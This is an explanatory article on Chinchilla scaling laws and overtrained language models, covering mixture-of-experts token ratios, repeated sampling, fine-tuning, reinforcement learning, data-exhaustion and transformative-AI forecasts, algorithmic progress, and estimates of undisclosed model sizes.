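Meta trained Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter. With Epoch AI's constants, a compute-optimal model with the same predicted loss would have about 34 billion parameters and train on 650 billion tokens, using less than a fifth of the compute. Because Llama 3 8B is smaller, it uses less compute per token served, and would make up the difference after serving about 11 trillion tokens. These estimates are rough because Meta used different text and a different training recipe from DeepMind. Meta also released the weights, so other people pay for much of the model's use, and many of them need a model that fits in limited memory.

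Open-weight models in general have moved the same way. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that their training tokens per active parameter had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, reaching roughly 400 in recent models, or about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

Many of these are mixture-of-experts models, which contain small sub-networks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. The active parameters are the ones used for any one token. They determine the compute per token, so their count is the N in both 6ND and 2NS. The other parameters still take up memory and still help the model, because different tokens use different experts.

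The table gives both counts. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 come from Epoch AI's data, and those for Qwen3 come from *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). The figures for the newest models come from the Chinese lab DeepSeek's own reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
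|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 1,875 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 670 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 22 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025) | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 36 trillion | 10,900 | 1,180 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 484 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 673 | 21 |
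| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,460 | 113 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 2,810 | 82 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 34 times as many tokens as the Chinchilla ratio recommends if only active parameters are counted, and almost exactly the recommended number if all parameters are counted. Neither comparison is quite right, because DeepMind derived the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter from dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) applies the ratio to active parameters, but experiments suggest that this gives too little training text. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) reanalyses an earlier set of runs and finds that the best number of tokens per active parameter rises with the number of experts at every compute budget.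 Tencent's *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) models the separate effects of total and active size on loss, using 446 experiments. It finds that the best share of active parameters shrinks as the total grows.

So part of Epoch AI's trend reflects the move to mixture-of-experts models, whose best ratio is higher than that of dense models. But the ratio has risen steeply in dense models too. Meta's LLaMA-65B was trained on 22 tokens per parameter in early 2023, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on 248 in September 2024, and LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B on 438 in July 2025.

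DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion parameters for each token it writes but only 8 billion for each token it reads, because most of the prompt skips the upper half of the network. Its serving cost therefore depends on the mix of reading and writing. DeepSeek designed it for agents, which read far more than they write.

### Several answers to each question

The break-even calculation assumes that the model answers each question once. For hard problems, users often have a model try many times and keep an answer that passes a check. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. A smaller model is less likely to succeed on each attempt, but it can make more attempts with the same compute.

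Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added k to DeepMind's formula:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L is the average negative logarithm of the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and G and γ are two more fitted constants. The training budget is 6ND, and the separate answering budget is 2Nk per token of answer, so for a fixed answering budget, halving the model's size doubles the number of attempts. The team also built a second version that predicts the success rate directly and accounts for some questions being harder than others.

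They fitted both versions to 106 checkpoints with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Of these, 85 came from Porian and colleagues' experiments, and the team trained the other 21 for much longer than is compute-optimal. Under both versions, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

The trained models support this. With equal compute budgets for training and for answering, the best overtrained model beat the best Chinchilla-style model on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model scored 49.9%, while a 455-million-parameter model scored 27.3%. The small model had trained on more than 3,000 tokens per parameter, and the answering budget allowed it about 27 attempts, compared with two for the larger model.

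It is unclear how far this applies to large models. All the models tested had fewer than a billion parameters, and some scores were close to zero even though the tasks were simple. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the overtrained model scored 0.14% against 0.07%. The measure also counts a question as solved if any attempt is right. This suits code with tests or proofs with a checker, but it overstates the benefit when nobody can tell which answer is correct.

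### Fine-tuning an overtrained model

After a model's main training on text, called pretraining, labs usually fine-tune it before releasing it, for example to follow instructions. Long pretraining can make fine-tuning harder. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, checkpoints trained on more text always did better. After fine-tuning on instructions, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about as well as one trained on 1.5 trillion.

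These checkpoints came from a single run, so they also differed in learning rate. To remove that difference, the team trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters separately for each token budget. The same amount of random noise did more damage to models that had trained longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Gentler fine-tuning reduced the damage but could limit what the model learned.

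Springer and colleagues did not see the problem in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and in OLMo-1B the problem began at around 2,500. The larger models may be protected by their size, or they may not have been trained long enough for the problem to appear.

Roberts and colleagues checked whether this cancels the advantage of overtraining. They fine-tuned their models on three question sets in two ways, and the best overtrained model still scored higher in every comparison. On science questions from SciQ, it scored 56.1% against 29.0% with one method, and 66.8% against 57.6% with the other. The recommended amount of overtraining fell somewhat, in line with Springer's finding, but stayed well above the Chinchilla ratio.

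The two results are compatible. Springer's team compared models of the same size and found a point where more training text starts to hurt, while Roberts's team compared small and large models on equal budgets. Because the small models got more attempts, the second result is less reassuring for a lab that wants one good answer per question.

### Reinforcement learning

Many labs follow pretraining with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces successful attempts. Generating an attempt takes about 2N operations per token, as in ordinary use, so heavy RL might seem to favour smaller models too.

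The companies behind the leading closed models don't disclose their sizes or token counts, so outsiders can only guess how far they overtrain. For his guess, Pope assumes that a lab spends about equally on pretraining, RL and serving. A model that serves 50 million tokens a second for two months serves roughly 200 trillion in total, and he infers a similar number for pretraining. The Chinchilla rule would give 2 trillion tokens for a model with 100 billion active parameters, so that model would be overtrained about 100-fold.

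Every input to this estimate is a guess, and equal spending on training and serving is only a rule of thumb. In the break-even table, serving costs about as much as training at the volume where the 35-billion-parameter model is the best choice, but nearly three times as much at the volume where the 20-billion-parameter model is best.

One experiment suggests that RL alone may not change the best size much. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then trained some of them on chess puzzles with RL. They fitted a law for the final puzzle score to 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, and used it to find the best way to divide a total compute budget between the two. The best share for RL rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter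 one. But the best number of pretraining tokens stayed close to the Chinchilla allocation for the compute spent on pretraining.

A likely reason is that larger models improved slightly faster for each unit of RL compute, even though each attempt used more compute. The calculation leaves out the cost of serving, which is the main reason to overtrain. Shen and colleagues found similar links between pretraining and RL in a language model trained on mathematics, but they used only one model size, so their results don't establish whether the best split also holds for text.

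For agents trained by RL without pretraining, the best split is also close to even. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google DeepMind to play two video games and measured size exponents of 0.44 and 0.43, so experience should grow slightly faster than model size. However, the best size did not rise steadily with compute in one of the games, and they doubt that every RL task has a scaling law.

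## Using the law to forecast AI progress

DeepMind's formula was meant to help labs plan training runs, but forecasters soon used it to estimate when training text will run out, how much compute human-level AI might need, how much past progress came from better methods, and how large the leading labs' undisclosed models are.

### Running out of text

In July 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *chinchilla's wild implications*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that data had replaced model size as the main constraint on language models, and that labs were building models far too big for the text they used. The post also claimed that no model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla, however large the model was.

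The claim follows from DeepMind's loss formula. An infinitely large model has a size term of zero, so its reducible loss is just the data term, B/D^β. If that term alone exceeds Chinchilla's whole reducible loss, extra size cannot close the gap. The result depends on which constants go into the formula:

| Constants | Infinitely large model, 300 billion tokens | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, as printed | 0.251 | 0.247 |
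| DeepMind, unrounded | 0.221 | 0.227 |
| Epoch AI's refit | 0.132 | 0.157 |

The claim that no model trained on Gopher's text could match Chinchilla, however large, holds only because the Chinchilla paper's printed constants are rounded. Under Epoch AI's refit, a model of about 2.2 trillion parameters would match it, using nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute. The refit better supports the broader argument that more text would have helped Gopher much more than more parameters. It attributes 0.050 of Gopher's loss to limited size and 0.132 to limited data.

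If text is the constraint, the next question is when it runs out. Let r be the number of tokens per parameter. Then N = D/r, and substituting this into C = 6ND gives

C = 6D²/r.

In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a single training run would use all of it at 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Overtrained models use more text for the same compute, so the limit falls to 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 100 tokens per parameter and 1.4 × 10²⁷ at 400, roughly the ratio in recent open-weight models.

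Training runs are approaching these limits. The New York Times put the training compute for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ operations, a figure repeated by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. With that much compute, a model would need about 58 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio and 129 trillion at 100 tokens per parameter.

The weak point of this forecast is the estimate of how much text is available. Villalobos and colleagues gave a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of the number of training tokens, so the limit could be anywhere from 3 × 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a hundredfold range.

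Labs can also get more training out of the available text by repeating it. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes over the same text worked almost as well as fresh text, with diminishing returns after that. The 300 trillion figure already allows for some repetition, so multiplying it by four would count the benefit twice. A lab that filters its data to keep only the best text has to repeat that text more. Patel and Han point out in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) that very strict filtering can require dozens of passes, which gives worse results than a larger collection of lower average quality.

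Synthetic text, which models write themselves, could remove the limit, but it also makes the calculation unreliable. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) notes that a lab that uses a lot of compute to generate each training token can keep the Chinchilla ratio and still use far more compute per token than 6N. Labs already use synthetic text widely, but Patel and Han did not test how far it can extend a collection without hurting performance. So C = 6D²/r gives the amount of compute at which a lab needs something other than new human text, rather than a date when progress stops.

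### Forecasting human-level AI

The best-known compute-based forecast came before Chinchilla. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Several of the report's estimates, called biological anchors, started from the computation a human brain performs and assumed a model of roughly comparable power. Cotra assumed that the amount of training data needed grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, and multiplied the result by a "horizon length", the time a model must act before it becomes clear whether it did well.

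Chinchilla replaced the exponent of 0.8 with about 1. For a model 10,000 times larger than the size at which the two rules agree, this multiplies the data requirement by 10,000^0.2, or about six. That change is modest for this forecast, because going from a horizon of one second to one of a year multiplies the data by about 30 million, and the report's combined distribution for training compute spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, criticised that width and objected that models of this kind predict only human-level AI, with no earlier milestones to test them against.

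Their alternative, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, starts from DeepMind's loss formula. Suppose a judge reads text one token at a time and decides whether a person or a model wrote it. An ideal judge knows both probability distributions, so each token shifts the odds a little toward the right answer. On average, this shift equals the gap between the model's loss and the true unpredictability of the text. If E in the formula is that unpredictability, the gap is the reducible loss.

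The reducible loss determines how much text an ideal judge needs to tell a model's writing from a human's. A judge who starts at even odds and stops at 90% confidence needs an average of about 1.76 tokens divided by the reducible loss. Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.157, so the judge needs only about 11 tokens. Halving the reducible loss doubles the number of tokens, a relation that *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* also derives. For the judge to need around 7,900 tokens, the length of a short scientific paper, a model's reducible loss would have to be about 1/700 of Chinchilla's.

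Human judges are much less sensitive than the ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu represented this with a "slowdown", which is how many times more text a person needs. A slowdown of 50 cuts the required improvement from 700-fold to 14-fold.

The next step is to convert loss into compute. When the split is right, reducible loss falls as compute to the power −αβ/(α+β). The exponent is 0.178 with the refit and 0.155 with DeepMind's own unrounded constants. Reducing the loss by a factor F therefore takes F^(1/0.178) or F^(1/0.155) times as much compute:

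| Judge's slowdown | Required cut in reducible loss | Compute multiple, exponent 0.178 | Compute multiple, exponent 0.155 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ideal judge) | 700-fold | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10 | 70-fold | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 8 × 10¹¹ |
| 50 | 14-fold | 3 × 10⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁷ |
| 250 | 2.8-fold | 320 | 770 |

The two exponents come from fits to largely the same runs, but for an ideal judge they give answers that differ by a factor of more than 200. The slowdown has an even larger effect. Barnett and Besiroglu's range for it, from about 10 at the 15th percentile to 289 at the 85th, changes the answer by roughly eight orders of magnitude. They proposed measuring the slowdown with experiments in which people would try to tell model output from human work.

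A less obvious problem is that the calculation assumes the fitted E exactly equals the unpredictability of human text. A 700-fold cut would leave a reducible loss of about 0.0002, but nobody knows E nearly that precisely. DeepMind's and Epoch AI's estimates differ by 0.12. Even if the formula has the right shape, its constants come from DeepMind's mixture of text, not from the scientific work the forecast is about.

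Critics also object that loss doesn't measure useful ability. A model could imitate the style of a scientific paper long before it could do the research, and most of its loss comes from details of wording unrelated to the science. Barnett and Besiroglu answer that the method gives only an upper bound. If an expert can't tell a model's long outputs from a competent person's, the model must be about as competent, because the expert would eventually notice mistakes in its reasoning. The reverse doesn't hold, since a program can play Go superbly without playing like a person. Reaching a loss of E would take infinite compute, but *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* explains that loss only has to come close enough.

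This defence is reasonable, but it makes the bound much less useful for predicting dates. With a slowdown of 50 and the exponent of 0.178, the bound is about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, well over a thousand times the New York Times figure for GPT-6 Astra. Transformative AI could arrive long before training runs reach that size without contradicting the method. Epoch AI combined the bound with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms to produce dates, but its *Direct Approach interactive model* warns that these dates are not the authors' all-things-considered views.

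Reinforcement learning has since made the gap between loss and ability much wider. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. Loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, so a forecast based on loss alone would have missed the progress between them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from these figures that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining.

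Researchers still use loss to follow progress in pretraining. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, now at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Denain calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The Chinchilla formula can't explain this change by itself, because its constants describe one training recipe and labs keep changing theirs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 OpenAI paper and now chief science officer of Anthropic, still recommends loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

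Much of the current debate about AI timelines starts from how quickly AI can speed up AI research, rather than from the Chinchilla law. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses models in which the crucial number is how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. The Chinchilla result matters in these models too, because it is one of the algorithmic improvements researchers have to count.

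### Measuring algorithmic progress

Forecasters want to know how much of AI's progress came from better methods, since methods can improve even when compute doesn't grow. The usual measure is how much more compute an old method would need to match a new one. By this measure, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the sources of that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The innovations they tested by removing them individually from small models accounted for less than a factor of 10, and others from the literature added less than another factor of 10. Allowing for gains that grow with scale raised the total they could explain to a factor of 6,930. They attributed 91% of the gain at the 2023 frontier to replacing older recurrent networks with transformers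 and moving from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's, with transformers accounting for most of it.

Epoch AI's refit shows why the gain from a better split grows. The first three columns below use Gundlach and colleagues' conversion of Kaplan's rule. The last column shows how many times less compute a run with a good split would need to reach the same loss.

| Training compute | Parameters under Kaplan's rule | Tokens under Kaplan's rule | Saving from the best split |
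|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 7.7 billion | 22 billion | 1.5-fold |
| 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP (Gopher) | 800 billion | 120 billion | 6.5-fold |
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (about GPT-4) | 10.6 trillion | 310 billion | 22-fold |

Under Kaplan's rule, the amount of training text grows only as compute to the power 0.27, so the data term in the loss shrinks as compute to the power −0.10. With the best split, the whole reducible loss shrinks faster, as compute to the power −0.18. Using too little text therefore raises the reducible loss by a larger proportion as the compute budget grows.

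Chinchilla counts as a twentyfold improvement when compared with what the old rule would have had labs do at a later, larger budget, which was to train a 10-trillion-parameter model on 310 billion tokens. No lab ever did that, so the real savings were smaller. Compared with models that labs did train, a well-split run could have matched Gopher with roughly 2 times less compute, GPT-3 with 1.6 times less, and the larger MT-NLG with 2.9 times less.

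An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP would find almost no benefit from switching from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule, because the two nearly agree at that budget. Patel and Han trained combinations of model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025 and measured the efficiency gains on a set of mostly multiple-choice tests. At the same budget, they attributed a 12-fold gain to better text and a 3.7-fold gain to better models. They think better text may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to spare.

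Erdil calls the switch to Chinchilla scaling a one-time effect, since a lab can't fix the same split twice. A past efficiency trend that includes the switch will therefore overstate future progress unless discoveries of similar value replace it. Davidson raises a related problem for forecasts in which AI improves its own algorithms while compute stays nearly constant, because innovations whose benefit depends on growing compute would then be worth less. Davidson expects this effect to be small, guessing that companies compare each new model with methods only months old, which leaves compute little time to grow.

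### Guessing the size of undisclosed models

Outsiders can estimate the size of a closed model from its speed and price. Erdil did this in December 2024, when OpenAI was serving GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than 55 tokens a second and cost $30. Using a model of how fast chips can generate text and at what price, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. By these estimates, frontier models had shrunk by close to a factor of ten.

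Erdil listed the move to Chinchilla's split as one reason models had shrunk, alongside heavy use of the models, training small models to copy larger ones, long reasoning when answering, and synthetic text. All of these favor smaller models, so it is hard to tell from a model's size which of them its developer acted on. Erdil expected the shrinking to stop, and gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4.

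Going from size to training compute needs one more guess. Since D = rN, training compute is

C = 6rN².

Erdil thought the estimate of GPT-4o's parameter count could be off by a factor of two. That would put the compute estimate off by a factor of four, because compute grows with the square of the parameter count when the ratio of training tokens to parameters, r, is fixed. The value of r is also uncertain, and could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to several hundred.

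Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 gave outsiders a rare chance to check such estimates. Jared Kaplan said that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, as Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who worked on the 2020 scaling paper, said outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute. A LessWrong discussion that backslashN started in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

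In that discussion, the forecaster Vladimir Nesov revised an earlier estimate for the Claude Opus 4 series from 650 billion active parameters at 120 tokens per parameter (3 × 10²⁶ FLOP) to 450 billion at 60 tokens per parameter (about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP). This reduced the estimated training compute by about a factor of four. To keep the estimate consistent with Anthropic's prices, Nesov also had to change assumptions about the number format used in training and how efficiently the chips run.

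The disclosure doesn't show that the revised estimate is right, because 10²⁶ FLOP could train a model with 910 billion active parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, 410 billion at 100, or 200 billion at 400. Anthropic's limit also doesn't apply to every Claude model. Nesov thinks the larger Fable and Mythos models probably exceeded it.

Anthropic said that most of its 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which makes presumed compute a less reliable guide to a model's ability. McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms and warned that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss some capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, which it expects to affect its own models more than most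 competitors'.
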